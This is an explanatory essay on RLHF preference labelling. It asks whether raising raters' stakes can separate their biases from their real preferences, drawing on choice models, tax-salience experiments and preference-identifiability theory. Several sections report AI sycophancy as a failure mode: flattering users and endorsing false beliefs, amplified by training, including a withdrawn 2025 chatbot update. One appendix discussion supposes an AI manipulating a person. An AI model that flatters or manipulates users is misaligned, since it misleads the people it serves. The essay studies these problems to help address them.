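# Does raising the stakes for human raters separate their biases from their real preferences?

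## Preference labels, and what can go wrong with them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is a way of training an AI system on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it when nobody can write a formula for a good answer, as is true for much of what people ask a chatbot. They pay raters (also called annotators or labellers) to compare answers. They then fit a statistical model to the comparisons and train the AI system to produce answers that this model scores highly.

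A comparison shows only which answer the rater picked. The rater may have picked it because of what they value, a mistake that most people make, or a lapse of attention, and the data look the same in each case. One way to try to tell these causes apart is to change what the rater stands to gain or lose, since people with more at stake might make fewer mistakes while still wanting the same things.

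### From the rater's screen to the trained model

Suppose a user has read that people use only 10 percent of their brains, and asks how to train the other 90. The AI system produces two answers. Answer A praises the user's curiosity, runs to five paragraphs and recommends eight exercises for the idle part of the brain. Answer B explains in three sentences that the 10 percent figure is a myth, that people use practically all of the brain, and that sleep and physical exercise help keep it healthy.

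A rater reads both answers and marks a position on a scale. Nathan Lambert, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale from early work at the AI company Anthropic that doesn't allow ties. The developers reduced each eight-point mark to a binary choice before training on it, and that recorded choice is a preference label. The label is only a relative judgement, so even when both answers are wrong, it still carries information about which is less bad. Labels are also expensive. Lambert puts the price of a smaller contract at about $500,000, with batches arriving over some six weeks.

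The labels go into a reward model, usually a language model altered so that it outputs a single number, a score, for each answer. To connect scores to choices, developers mostly use the Bradley–Terry rule, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. With the rationality parameter β included, it reads:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (r(A) − r(B))))

Here P is the probability that the rater picks A, r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, and e is a constant, about 2.718. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten to both doesn't change P. The parameter β, which is zero or more, describes how reliably the rater picks the answer with the higher score. If A scores one point above B, a rater picks A about 73 percent of the time when β = 1, 95 percent when β = 3, and half the time when β = 0. The usual version of the rule amounts to setting β to 1 for every rater,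 according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023).

Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, Lambert gives the penalty as −log P, where P is the probability the model assigned to the rater's choice. With β at 1, the penalty is 0.13 if the model scores the chosen answer two points above the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores it two points below. Over many thousands of pairs, reducing this penalty pushes scores up for whatever the chosen answers have in common.

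In the reinforcement learning step that follows, the AI system writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. No rater has to look at these answers. If the reward model has learned from the labels to score five flattering paragraphs above three accurate sentences, the AI system will write more flattering paragraphs, including on topics that no rater saw.

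### What a label for the longer answer could mean

Suppose the rater picked A. This may be the rater's real preference, meaning the ranking they would stand by on informed reflection, if such a ranking exists. A rater who knows the 10 percent claim is false might still think encouragement does this user more good than a correction. That view would be unusual, but it would be a judgment about what makes an answer good rather than a mistake.

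The rater may instead have mistaken length for thoroughness, enjoyed the friendly opening and never checked the claim. If shown that the claim is a myth, this rater would be embarrassed and switch to B. This is a bias, meaning a systematic influence on the choice that the rater would disown on informed reflection. A third rater may have misclicked, or been judging the two-hundredth pair of the day, and could just as easily have erred in B's favour. Variation with no consistent direction is noise.

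Length and flattery are examples of cues, features of an answer or its presentation that may sway a label. The cue effect is how far a cue shifts the chance that raters choose an answer, whether that shift is an error or a real preference. Most of the evidence concerns cue effects in this neutral sense. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) looked at 2,500 examples from a widely used set of training data. When only one answer contained a list or similar structure, the human raters had chosen it 65.5 percent of the time. They may have been biased towards answers that look organised, or they may have found lists easier to read.

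It is also unclear whether choosing a flattering AI reflects a bias or a real preference. In an experiment reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI system, then chose which they would most like to keep talking to. They chose the sycophantic one 54.6 percent of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to report that it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to report that it gave the most useful advice. So they apparently did not choose it mainly because they mistook flattery for good advice. They may have wanted to feel understood and got what they wanted. But they might not endorse that choice on reflection, since, as *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) points out, what people say they want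 from AI may differ from what they prefer in use. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, go further and doubt that many labels express a preference at all.

The Bradley–Terry rule allows for noise but not for bias. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) object to a fixed β because it treats every departure from the rater's true ranking as uniform random error. The formula supports their objection, since the answer with the higher score wins at least half the time whatever the value of β. If most raters pick the answer that they would reject on reflection, no value of β can reproduce their choices from their real preferences, and the rule can fit the data only by giving the worse answer the higher score.

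### Why more raters do not help with a shared bias

Raters disagree a lot. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a project in which even screened raters agreed with one another only about 73 percent of the time. Some of the disagreement must be real difference in taste, but developers can remove whatever part is noise by collecting more labels. *Can individual subjective confidence in training questions predict group performance* explains that when people choose between two options, errors tend to cancel under majority rule if people are right more often than not and make different mistakes.

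If each rater independently has a 60 percent chance of picking B, the answer they would all endorse on reflection, then a majority of 101 raters picks B about 98 percent of the time. If flattery pulls every rater slightly toward the other answer, so that the chance of picking B falls to 45 percent, the majority is wrong about 84 percent of the time. With 1,001 raters, it is wrong 99.9 percent of the time, because extra labels reduce random error but not the bias the raters share.

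Developers rarely collect a hundred labels on one pair, but fitting a reward model to thousands of similar pairs averages the labels in much the same way and has the same limit. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, a theoretical paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, finds a corresponding limit in preference training, where more data from the same source does not reduce the trained model's reliance on irrelevant features.

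### How training amplifies a small tilt

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains why even a split as small as 55–45 can matter. Sycophancy here is an AI system's tendency to endorse what the user believes even when the user is wrong, as Answer A does.

The paper starts from an idealised description of the last training step. Training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(t × r), where r is the answer's score and t is how hard the training pushes towards high scores, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. (The paper's symbol for t is β, but it is unrelated to the β that describes raters' rationality.) Suppose an AI system goes along with the brain myth in 20 percent of its answers before this step, and raters shown one answer that goes along with the myth and one that corrects it pick the first 55 percent of the time.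 Under the Bradley–Terry rule with β = 1, that split corresponds to a score gap of only 0.2. With the same split in the labels throughout, the formula gives a sycophancy rate of 23 percent at t = 1, 41 percent at t = 5, 65 percent at t = 10 and 93 percent at t = 20.

More generally, Shapira and colleagues prove that when the push is weak, sycophancy rises if agreeing answers have a higher average score than correcting ones. If the Bradley–Terry rule describes the raters properly, this happens exactly when their log-odds of choosing agreement over correction (the logarithm of the ratio between the two chances) are positive on average. Agreement can win most comparisons without meeting this condition, because a few pairs in which raters overwhelmingly reject the agreeing answer can outweigh many narrow wins. Under a strong push, rare answers with very high scores can also reverse the direction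 in which sycophancy changes.

They then checked how common the tilt is, using factual questions that each included a user's mistaken belief. For each question they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. When the researchers had an AI system write several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy on those questions rose with the number of answers written. On the remaining questions, which were the majority, it fell.

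Raters don't account for all of this. The theory assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation, so that any tilt in the scores must come from the labels, but real reward models also add biases of their own, which better labels would not remove. Bharadwaj and colleagues built pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness). On average, these features had a slight negative correlation with people's choices (−0.12) and a clear positive one with a reward model's (+0.36). The labels themselves seem to favour agreement only modestly and inconsistently. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three preference datasets and found that the chosen answers were somewhat more validating on average, with many ties, and that the largest margins were often in cases where agreeing was appropriate.

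In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traced the problem to several changes that probably acted together. These included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which the company thought had likely amplified the sycophancy. Users lose nothing by clicking either button, whether the answer is good or bad.

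### Ways of raising the stakes

Stakes are what the rater or others could gain or lose from a judgement. They are low for most paid raters, because the pay is the same whichever answer they pick.

The obvious remedy is to pay raters for accuracy. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) assumes that unmonitored raters will drift into "random effort-saving annotations", and studies how to monitor them and tie their rewards to the results. This kind of pay requires a standard to score labels against, such as a known right answer or an expert's verdict. The brain question has such a standard, but there is none for how warm a condolence letter should sound. Raters paid to match an expert on that question have a reason to report the expert's taste instead of their own.

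Raters can also be made to live with their choices. Someone choosing between two training plans, for example, could be told that they will follow the chosen plan for a month. Ordinary labelling already does this to a small degree. Lambert notes that multi-turn conversations traditionally continue from the answer the rater chose, so a bad choice makes the next few minutes of conversation worse. This approach requires no answer key, but the consequences have to be real, and they fall on the rater, who may not want what the eventual user wants.

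Finally, a developer can require raters to justify their choices to someone, such as a supervisor or another rater who preferred the other answer. Raters then mostly risk their reputation. A rater who expects to defend Answer A has a reason to check the 10 percent claim first, but also a reason to pick whichever answer is easiest to defend.

In its simplest form, the proposal is to collect labels on the same kinds of pairs at ordinary stakes and at much higher stakes, then compare them. If flattery sways raters less at higher stakes, developers treat the influence that disappears as bias and correct for it. They treat any influence that remains as something people want and leave it in. This assumes that higher stakes make raters more careful without changing what they value.

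The appeal of raising the stakes is that nobody has to decide beforehand which influences on raters are errors. Most alternatives need a person or a system to decide that. Horter and colleagues, for example, have a language model estimate how likely each label is to reflect a cognitive bias, and give the suspect labels less weight. They tested this on simulated labels for questions where an unbiased answer was available for comparison. The condolence letter has no such answer to check against, and a judge that marked down every warm answer might discard a preference that raters really have. If the proposal works, raters settle the question themselves by what they choose when the choice matters to them.

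## How a change in stakes could reveal a bias

Higher stakes may change a rater's behavior in several ways, which makes it harder to compare labels collected at low and high stakes. A rater with more to lose may stop guessing, choose more consistently, check facts or resist flattery, and each of these affects the labels differently. To count a change as evidence of bias, a developer has to separate it from the others, which requires a slightly more complex formula than the Bradley–Terry rule.

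### The model and what it assumes

Take two answers, A and B, and a cue that favours one of them. Suppose that at stakes s a rater chooses A with these log-odds:

log-odds of A = β(s) × [Δu + b(s) × z]

Log-odds of zero mean an even split, and higher log-odds mean the rater picks A more often. Δu is the difference in value between A and B according to the rater's real preference. The number z is +1 when the cue favours A and −1 when it favours B. The bias, b(s), is how far the cue wrongly shifts the comparison, in the same units as Δu. The rationality parameter β(s) now depends on the stakes too, because a careful rater may choose more reliably.

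When b is zero, this is the Bradley–Terry rule again. When b is larger than Δu and the cue favours the worse answer, raters pick the worse answer most of the time. Suppose a correction is worth 0.4 more than a flattering answer, but the bias towards flattery is 0.6. Raters then pick the correction 45 percent of the time when β is 1 and only 35 percent when β is 3, so raising β alone makes them choose the worse answer more consistently.

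A change in stakes can reveal the bias only if Δu does not depend on s (the stability assumption), b(s) falls as s rises, and the developer can distinguish that fall from a change in β. The third condition is a matter of arithmetic and design, but whether real preferences stay the same while biases shrink is an empirical question about people.

Economists have used similar assumptions. In *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, Goldin and Reck (2018) study choices that shift with a "frame", a feature of the situation that doesn't affect what people want, such as which option is the default. They define a "decision quality instrument" as something that changes how easily the frame sways people without changing what they prefer. Time pressure might be one, as might memorising a ten-digit number before choosing. The proposal for raters amounts to using stakes as such an instrument.

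Their illustration uses invented figures for a company that wants its customers' data. When customers have to opt in, 40 percent share their data. When they have to opt out, 65 percent do. If the default never leads anyone to choose the opposite, then 40 percent want to share and 35 percent refuse whatever the default is, and the remaining 25 percent follow it. Suppose an instrument then makes people less susceptible to the default, and the two figures become 45 and 50 percent. Only 5 percent of customers still follow the default, and a quarter of the 20 percent who stopped following it want to share.

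So the method reveals the preferences of people who stopped following the default because of the instrument, but not those of the 5 percent who still follow it. We also can't assume that customers who ignored the default from the start are representative, since 53 percent of them wanted to share, compared with at most 50 percent of the whole population.

### Cues that a developer can randomise

Developers can separate the effects of some cues from raters' preferences without changing the stakes. Suppose raters favour whichever answer appears first on the screen. The developer can show A first to half of them and B first to the other half, so that z is +1 as often as −1. Averaging the two log-odds cancels the bias and leaves β × Δu. With Δu = 1, b = 0.6 and β = 1, the log-odds are 1.6 when A comes first and 0.4 when it comes second. Their average is 1, the same as without the bias.

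Averaging the percentages instead of the log-odds is slightly less accurate. Raters pick A 83.2 percent of the time in one order and 59.9 percent in the other, which averages to 71.5 percent, but without the bias they would pick it 73.1 percent of the time. Goldin and Reck make the same point about referendums, where randomising between two wordings pulls the average vote towards half. In this model the better answer still wins, but a strong bias can hide most of its lead. If b were 3, a real difference of 1 would look like a difference of about 0.2. A developer can avoid this by recording the order and including it when fitting the reward model.

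Randomising position works because everyone agrees beforehand that position adds nothing to an answer. Goldin and Reck contrast a frame, such as which option is the default, with the season. Someone who picks hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer has not made a mistake, because the weather changes what they want. People disagree about whether flattery sways choices without changing what raters want, as a default does, or changes what they want, as the weather does.

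A developer can still run an experiment on flattery, by writing each answer with and without the praise and randomising which version raters see. This measures how far praise shifts choices. It doesn't show how much of that shift the raters would disown. For cues that belong to an answer's content, it helps to split Δu into the value that the cue really has and everything else:

log-odds of A = β(s) × [Δv + (w + b(s)) × z]

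Here w is the value raters really place on the cue, and Δv is the real difference between the answers apart from it. Labels collected at a single level of stakes can show at most the sum of w and the bias b. An impossibility theorem in the next section makes this limit much more general. If raising the stakes shrinks b but leaves w unchanged, any change in the sum is a change in bias. This is why stakes matter mainly for cues like length, warmth and flattery.

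### Why the gap can mislead

The natural measure is how much more often raters choose A when the cue favors it than when the cue is against it. The table uses the earlier example, with Δu = 1 and raters who have no real preference for the cue.

| Situation | β | b | A chosen with the cue | A chosen against the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stakes | 1 | 0.6 | 83% | 60% |
| More reliable, same bias | 1.5 | 0.6 | 92% | 65% |
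| More reliable, half the bias | 1.5 | 0.3 | 88% | 74% |
| Far more reliable, same bias | 4 | 0.6 | 99.8% | 83% |

When β rises to 1.5 and the bias doesn't change, the gap widens from 23 points to 27. A developer watching the gap would wrongly conclude that higher stakes had made raters more biased. When β rises to 4, the gap narrows to 17 points, because the choices made with the cue have almost reached 100 percent and can't rise much further. The developer would then wrongly conclude that the bias had shrunk.

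Switching from percentages to log-odds removes the ceiling, but the measure still depends on both β and the bias b. Half the difference between the two log-odds equals β × b, so if β doubled while b halved, it would stay the same and a large fall in bias would go unnoticed.

### Comparing ratios instead

The average of the two log-odds is β × Δu, and half their difference is β × b. Dividing the second by the first cancels β and leaves b/Δu. At ordinary stakes this ratio is 0.6/1, or 0.6. If β rises to 1.5 and the bias stays the same, the ratio is 0.9/1.5, which is still 0.6. If the bias also halves, the ratio is 0.45/1.5, or 0.3. For a cue that raters may really value, the same division gives (w + b)/Δv.

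Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere, who study consumer choice, turned this idea into a statistical test in 1993. To apply this test to labels, the developer would describe each answer by features such as accuracy, length, flattery and tone, and estimate how much weight raters give each feature at low stakes and at high stakes. A change in β alone multiplies all the weights by the same number. So the developer would then fit both sets of labels together, forcing the weights to be the same except for one multiplier. If this joint model fits about as well as two separate ones, the stakes changed only how reliably raters chose. If it fits clearly worse, some weights changed relative to others, and the developer can check whether the weight on flattery is one of them.

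*The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* describes a "pure scale effect", in which all of a consumer's weights rise or fall together, and notes that some researchers attribute much of the apparent variety in consumers' tastes to it. A developer who compared raw weights across stakes could similarly mistake a change in raters' reliability for a change in their biases or preferences.

The ratio is a reliable measure of the cue's weight only if the weight of the feature in the denominator stays the same. Comparisons identify only products such as β × Δu, not β itself. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) has the same limitation, since its procedure first recovers each person's preference parameter multiplied by β and has to estimate β in a separate step. So when a ratio falls, either the cue has lost weight or the feature in the denominator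 has gained weight.

Accuracy is probably a bad choice for the denominator, because its own weight can change with the stakes. Suppose raters really value a warm tone, with w = 0.6 and no bias. At ordinary stakes they only skim for errors, so a difference in accuracy counts for 1 in their choices. At high stakes they check the facts, and it counts for 2. The ratio of warmth to accuracy falls from 0.6 to 0.3, just as it would if a bias had halved. A developer who interpreted the drop that way would treat half of a real preference as an error. A safer reference is something raters notice without effort at any stakes, such as whether an answer follows the user's request for a list. Using several references is safer still, because the developer can check whether their weights stay in the same proportion to one another.

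### A working example from sales taxes

Sales taxes in the United States offer an unusually good way to measure a bias, because the response to a dollar of tax can be compared with the response to a dollar on the posted price. Shops there usually post prices without the tax, so buyers have to work it out, and many don't. Morrison and Taubinsky (2019), in *Rules of Thumb and Attention Elasticities*, had 1,534 people shop online for household products in three kinds of store, with no sales tax, their local tax or triple that tax. They then measured how much a dollar of tax put people off, as a fraction of the effect of a dollar on the posted price. At the lowest price and the ordinary tax rate, people reacted as if the tax were 23 percent of its real size, compared with 79 percent at the highest price and the triple rate. Because the measure is a ratio, people choosing more reliably in general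 would not have produced this rise.

*Attention Variation and Welfare* (Taubinsky and Rees-Jones, 2018) describes an earlier experiment with 2,998 people that found a smaller change in the same direction. Tripling the tax raised the weight people gave it from 25 percent to just under 50 percent. The analysis assumes that the value people place on a product does not depend on the tax. This is the stability assumption in another setting, where it is easy to accept because a higher tax doesn't make a cleaning spray any more useful. It is harder to be sure that raters still want the same things from an answer when they face a penalty or have to follow the advice.

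Morrison and Taubinsky also found that averages can hide opposite mistakes. Some people overreacted to ordinary taxes, and the most extreme acted as if the tax were at least 2.2 times its real size. When the tax tripled, some people lowered the weight they gave it by 0.94 or more, even though the average weight rose. The same could happen with raters if some mark long answers up and others mark them down. The average bias could then stay near zero at every level of stakes while both groups got better at ignoring length.

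To look for groups like these without mistaking chance differences for real ones, the researchers sorted people by their decisions about one product and measured them on the other two. When the tax tripled, the weight people gave it rose from 0.25 to 0.64 in the group that had largely ignored the ordinary tax, and from 1.04 to 1.20 in the group that had reacted fully. A developer could likewise sort raters on one set of pairs and compare their ratios on another.

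Using the same raters at both levels also matters, because better pay might attract people with different tastes, which could change the ratio. Pooling the raters' labels makes this hard to detect. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that when raters differ, pairwise choices alone cannot identify how preferences are distributed among them, and that rankings of three or more answers are necessary. With scores out of 100, some raters compress the scale and others stretch it, as *PEBS* (2026) observes, and a pooled model can mistake those habits for differences in the quality of the answers.

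### Raters who sometimes guess

The ratio cancels β because the formula treats unreliability as a single multiplier on the log-odds. Guessing doesn't work like that. In the model behind *How Humans Help LLMs*, a rater attends to a pair with probability η (the Greek letter eta) and otherwise flips a coin. If an attentive rater would choose A with probability p, the label favours A with probability:

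η × p + (1 − η)/2

Suppose raters guess on one label in five, so that η = 0.8. Even the best answer can then win at most 90 percent of the labels. Guessing pulls extreme percentages towards the middle more than moderate ones, which distorts the ratio.

With Δu = 1, b = 0.6 and β = 1, the distortion is small. Attentive raters would pick A 83 percent of the time with the cue and 60 percent against it. The label shares are 77 and 58 percent, so the ratio is 0.58 instead of 0.60. The distortion is serious when β is 3. Attentive raters would then pick A 99 percent of the time with the cue and 77 percent against it, but the label shares are 89 and 71 percent, and the ratio is 0.40 instead of 0.60.

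This can produce a false discovery. If higher stakes raise β from 1 to 3 while raters go on guessing at the same rate, the measured ratio falls from 0.58 to 0.40, and a developer sees a bias fading that hasn't changed at all. It can also hide a true one. Suppose β is 3 throughout, and higher stakes stop the guessing while cutting the bias from 0.6 to 0.4. The measured ratio is 0.40 before and 0.40 after. (When the bias is larger than the real difference between the answers, guessing pushes the ratio up instead of down.)

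A developer who knows η can correct the observed share by subtracting (1 − η)/2 and dividing the result by η. To estimate η, *How Humans Help LLMs* proposes giving raters some pairs twice and counting how often their two labels match. In that model, the labels match with probability 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2, where δ describes how much even an attentive rater wavers. If the labels match 90 percent of the time and δ is zero, then η is 0.8. If δ is 0.1, the same match rate implies that η is 0.89.

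The repeated pairs therefore have to be easy. On a close pair, an attentive rater who picks A 60 percent of the time, independently on each occasion, will contradict themselves 48 percent of the time, almost as often as someone flipping a coin. On a pair with an obviously better answer, nearly all the contradictions come from guessing. Under the model, raters are also equally likely to guess on every pair, but a rater faced with two long technical answers at the end of a shift seems more likely to guess than one faced with two jokes. An η measured on easy pairs may then be too high for the pairs that matter.

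### What response times add

Everything so far assumes that the noise in people's choices has a particular symmetrical shape. In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) show that this assumption can lead to the wrong conclusion about what someone prefers. In their example, a person whose appetite for risk varies from day to day chooses between 1 dollar for certain and a 1-in-20 chance of 20 dollars. The person takes the safe dollar 60 percent of the time, but strongly prefers the gamble on the other days, so the gamble is worth slightly more to them averaged over all days. Anyone who assumed symmetrical noise would infer that they prefer the safe dollar. Choice percentages can't reveal a preference without some assumption about the noise.

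Response times can provide the missing information, because people generally decide faster when one option seems much better to them. If the minority choices came from strong feelings, they should be quick. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that A has the higher average value if, at every moment, at least as many choices have gone to A as to B. Suppose 60 out of 100 raters pick A. If A was level or ahead at every moment, the majority's choice has the higher average value. If B led by 25 to 15 after twenty seconds, the test is inconclusive. The test works for any distribution of noise, as long as a larger perceived difference always means a faster choice.

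Response times can also show why raters became more reliable. The drift-diffusion model, a standard account in psychology, describes a decision as a running tally of evidence. The tally fluctuates randomly but drifts towards the option that seems better, and the person chooses when it reaches one of two boundaries. *ResponseRank* (2025), which uses response times to train reward models, states the usual assumption that the drift is proportional to the difference in value between the options. In this model, a rater can become more reliable by waiting for more evidence, which corresponds to boundaries that are further apart, or by extracting evidence faster, which corresponds to a stronger drift.

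Suppose raters pick A 83 percent of the time at ordinary stakes. Setting the boundaries 50 percent farther apart raises this to 92 percent, and so does increasing the drift by 50 percent. But the average decision takes 88 percent longer with the wider boundaries and 16 percent less time with the faster drift. A developer who records decision times can therefore tell whether higher stakes made raters more cautious, which widens the boundaries, or more perceptive, which increases the drift.

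Some existing methods for AI training would need adapting for this purpose. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that a model cannot, in general, adapt to a new kind of rater from that rater's binary labels alone, and that adding response times makes this possible. The proof assumes that the boundaries are a fixed distance apart, so the average choice (counting A as +1 and B as −1) divided by the average time is proportional to the difference in value. But if higher stakes increase that distance by half, this quantity falls by a third, and extra caution looks like a weaker preference. Dividing the cue's effect by that of a reference feature would cancel the error, as it cancels β. Response times may also reduce the data needed for such comparisons. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) cites work in which researchers learned preferences from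 substantially less data by combining response times with choices.

Response times don't separate a bias from a real preference, however. In the drift-diffusion model, the tally moves with Δu + b × z, so a rater who is wrongly drawn to flattery drifts towards it just as one who values it does. The proof in *Time Will Tell* has the same limit, because it assumes that noise averages out to zero, and a steady bias doesn't. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues suggest that when two frames lead to opposite choices, response times may indicate which frame is closer to people's true preferences. But they caution that impulsive reactions can disturb the link between speed and preference, and that researchers will need to separate deciding time from reading time. Reading time is a serious complication when one answer is five paragraphs long and the other is three sentences.

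### Why a partial fall does not show where the bias would end

Suppose a developer has dealt with all of this and finds that flattery's weight relative to a good reference feature fell from 0.6 to 0.3 when the stakes rose. If the stability assumption holds, at least 0.3 of the original weight was bias. The remaining 0.3 could be a real taste for praise, with no bias left, or it could be more bias that still higher stakes would remove. Raters might also dislike praise on reflection, in which case w is negative and the weight would eventually fall below zero.

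In the tax experiments, the correct weight on the tax is known to be 1, because a dollar of tax costs the same as a dollar of price. A weight of 0.79 at the highest stakes therefore means that participants still responded as if the tax were 21 percent smaller than it was. There is no comparable benchmark for how much a kind opening sentence should count.

Even after trying several levels of stakes, a developer may not be able to tell whether raters have any real taste for flattery. Suppose the flattery weight is 0.6 at ordinary pay, 0.4 at double pay and 0.3 at triple pay. Two different curves fit these points exactly. One moves halfway to 0.2 with each step and levels off there. The other follows the formula 1.2/(s + 1), where s is the multiple of ordinary pay, and approaches zero. At four times ordinary pay, the curves predict 0.25 and 0.24, a difference that would take a great many labels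 to detect. At ten times, they predict 0.20 and 0.11. The developer would therefore need very high stakes to distinguish the curves, and would still have to extrapolate beyond the highest level tried.

The bias also need not fall smoothly as the stakes rise. In Morrison and Taubinsky's simplest model, people rely on a rule of thumb until the stakes justify the effort of working out the tax. For people who underestimate the tax, the weight they give it is either the rule of thumb's weight or 1 − k/s, whichever is larger, where s is the stakes relative to their starting level and k depends on how much effort thinking takes. If the rule of thumb gives 0.25 and k is 1.5, doubling the stakes changes nothing, tripling them raises the weight to 0.5, and multiplying them by fifteen raises it to 0.9. Someone who only doubled the stakes would conclude that effort makes no difference.

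Raising the stakes should not change errors that have nothing to do with effort. Morrison and Taubinsky list several explanations of this kind for ignoring a tax, including false beliefs about it and not knowing how to do the calculation. If paid more, the rater who sincerely believes that people use 10 percent of their brains may read both answers twice, think hard and still choose the flattering one.

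## Why labels alone cannot show which influences are errors

The log-odds formula assumes that raters tend to choose what they value and that biases pull them away from it. A developer can't learn this from the labels, because very different accounts of what raters want fit the same choices equally well. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proves this for behaviour in general. The result doesn't rule out the proposal to raise the stakes, but part of the case for it has to come from outside the labels.

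### Any preference fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as two parts, a reward function and a planner. The reward function, R, represents what the person wants by giving every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1. The planner, p, turns those wants into actions, and contains all of the person's skill, carelessness and bias. Applying the planner to the reward function gives a policy, p(R) = π, which specifies what the person does in each situation. An observer sees only π and has to work out both p and R from it.

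According to the theorem, for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof is to let the planner be "do π, whatever the reward function is", where π is the policy. So when the rater picks the flattering answer about the idle 90 percent of the brain, some planner produces that choice whether the rater loves accuracy but is very bad at recognising it, hates accuracy and is good at avoiding it, or only wants answers with an even number of words.

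Further observation doesn't help, since the theorem already assumes that the observer knows the person's complete policy. Unlike adding ten to every score in the Bradley–Terry rule, this ambiguity can do harm. Whatever an AI system does on the person's behalf, at least one reward function that fits the person's behaviour makes the loss at least half the worst loss that any course of action could cause.

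### Why simpler explanations are no better

An obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation, as scientists do. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes an explanation out. Three absurd explanations do very well on this measure:

- The rater wants nothing. The reward function is zero everywhere, and the planner carries out the policy regardless.
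- The rater wants to do exactly what they do. The reward is 1 for the action they take and 0 for any other, and the planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. This rater never makes a mistake.
- The rater hates everything they do. The reward is −1 for the action they take and 0 for any other, and the planner always takes the action with the lowest reward.

Each of these three explanations needs only a few lines of code on top of a program for the policy. No explanation can be much shorter than that program, because applying an explanation's planner to its reward function produces the policy. So all three are close to the minimum length.

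A fourth rival explanation is more troubling because it reverses one that a developer would accept. In the earlier example, raters picked the correction only 45 percent of the time when β was 1, because a bias of 0.6 towards flattery outweighed the correction's real advantage of 0.4. Under the rival explanation, the flattering answer is really worth 0.4 more, the bias of 0.6 favours the correction, and β is −1, so raters tend to pick the answer that attracts them less. They again pick the correction 45 percent of the time. If higher stakes move β from 1 to 3 in the first explanation and from −1 to −3 in the rival, the predictions still match.

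Armstrong and Mindermann write this reversed pair as (−p, −R). Turning one version into the other takes little more than two minus signs, so a preference for short programs can favour either by a few symbols at most. Which one it favours may depend on the programming language. Developers exclude the reversed version by requiring β to be zero or more, which is a reasonable assumption about people but doesn't come from the labels.

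Physicists can ignore a similar ambiguity. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that if two physical theories make identical predictions, no data will ever change their relative probability, but either can be used to make predictions. But a developer who confuses R with −R would train the AI system to produce the answers that raters like least, because the reward function determines what the system learns to do.

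Armstrong and Mindermann's argument is weaker where they conjecture that any sensible explanation of human behaviour is more complex than the absurd ones. A sensible explanation would have to state the size of every bias and explain why, for example, an irrelevant number seems to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. But human behaviour is complicated too, and they don't rule out that a sensible explanation might be the shortest way to generate it. Even then, the reversed version of that explanation would be only a few symbols longer.

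Other measures of simplicity don't make the approach work either. In the paper's analysis, the absurd explanations remain competitive when a program's running time counts as well as its length, though for two of them the planner must be able to read the program that computes the reward. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three. But it would still allow an explanation in which a person wants nothing in half of their situations and wants exactly what they do in the other half.

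### High-stakes choices are still behaviour

In the theorem, the stakes are another feature of the situation, so a single policy describes what a rater picks when ten cents is at stake and when a hundred dollars is.

An appendix to the paper gives a useful model, although it concerns manipulation rather than pay. A person acts one way normally and another way after an AI system has manipulated them. Two explanations predict these same actions. The person may be rational in both conditions but want different things in each, or they may want the same things in both but have their judgement overridden by the manipulation.

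Replace manipulation with a large bonus. Suppose a rater picks the flattering answer at flat pay and the correction when the bonus is on offer. At least three stories fit:

| What the rater wants | Why the choice changes | Which label to trust |
|---|---|---|
| The correction, at any pay | Carelessness at flat pay | The high-stakes one |
| The flattering answer, at any pay | The bonus makes them report what they think the checker wants | The low-stakes one |
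| Whatever suits the current pay | Their preference really changes | Each at its own level of pay |

The proposal to raise the stakes assumes the top row, which is often but not always the most plausible. For example, a witness threatened with violence testifies at very high stakes, but nobody thinks the threat brings the testimony closer to what the witness believes.

Raising the stakes can also leave two explanations of a choice as hard to tell apart as before. In another appendix, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that his hand is better. Either way, doubling the pot gives her more reason to think hard, and she may still call.

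Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that the steps of Alice's reasoning could reveal whether she is showing a bias or a real preference. But an observer would still have to know what each step means, and nobody can read that from a human brain the way they can read variable names in a program. A developer would also have to interpret a rater's response times or eye movements.

### Would a few shared assumptions be enough?

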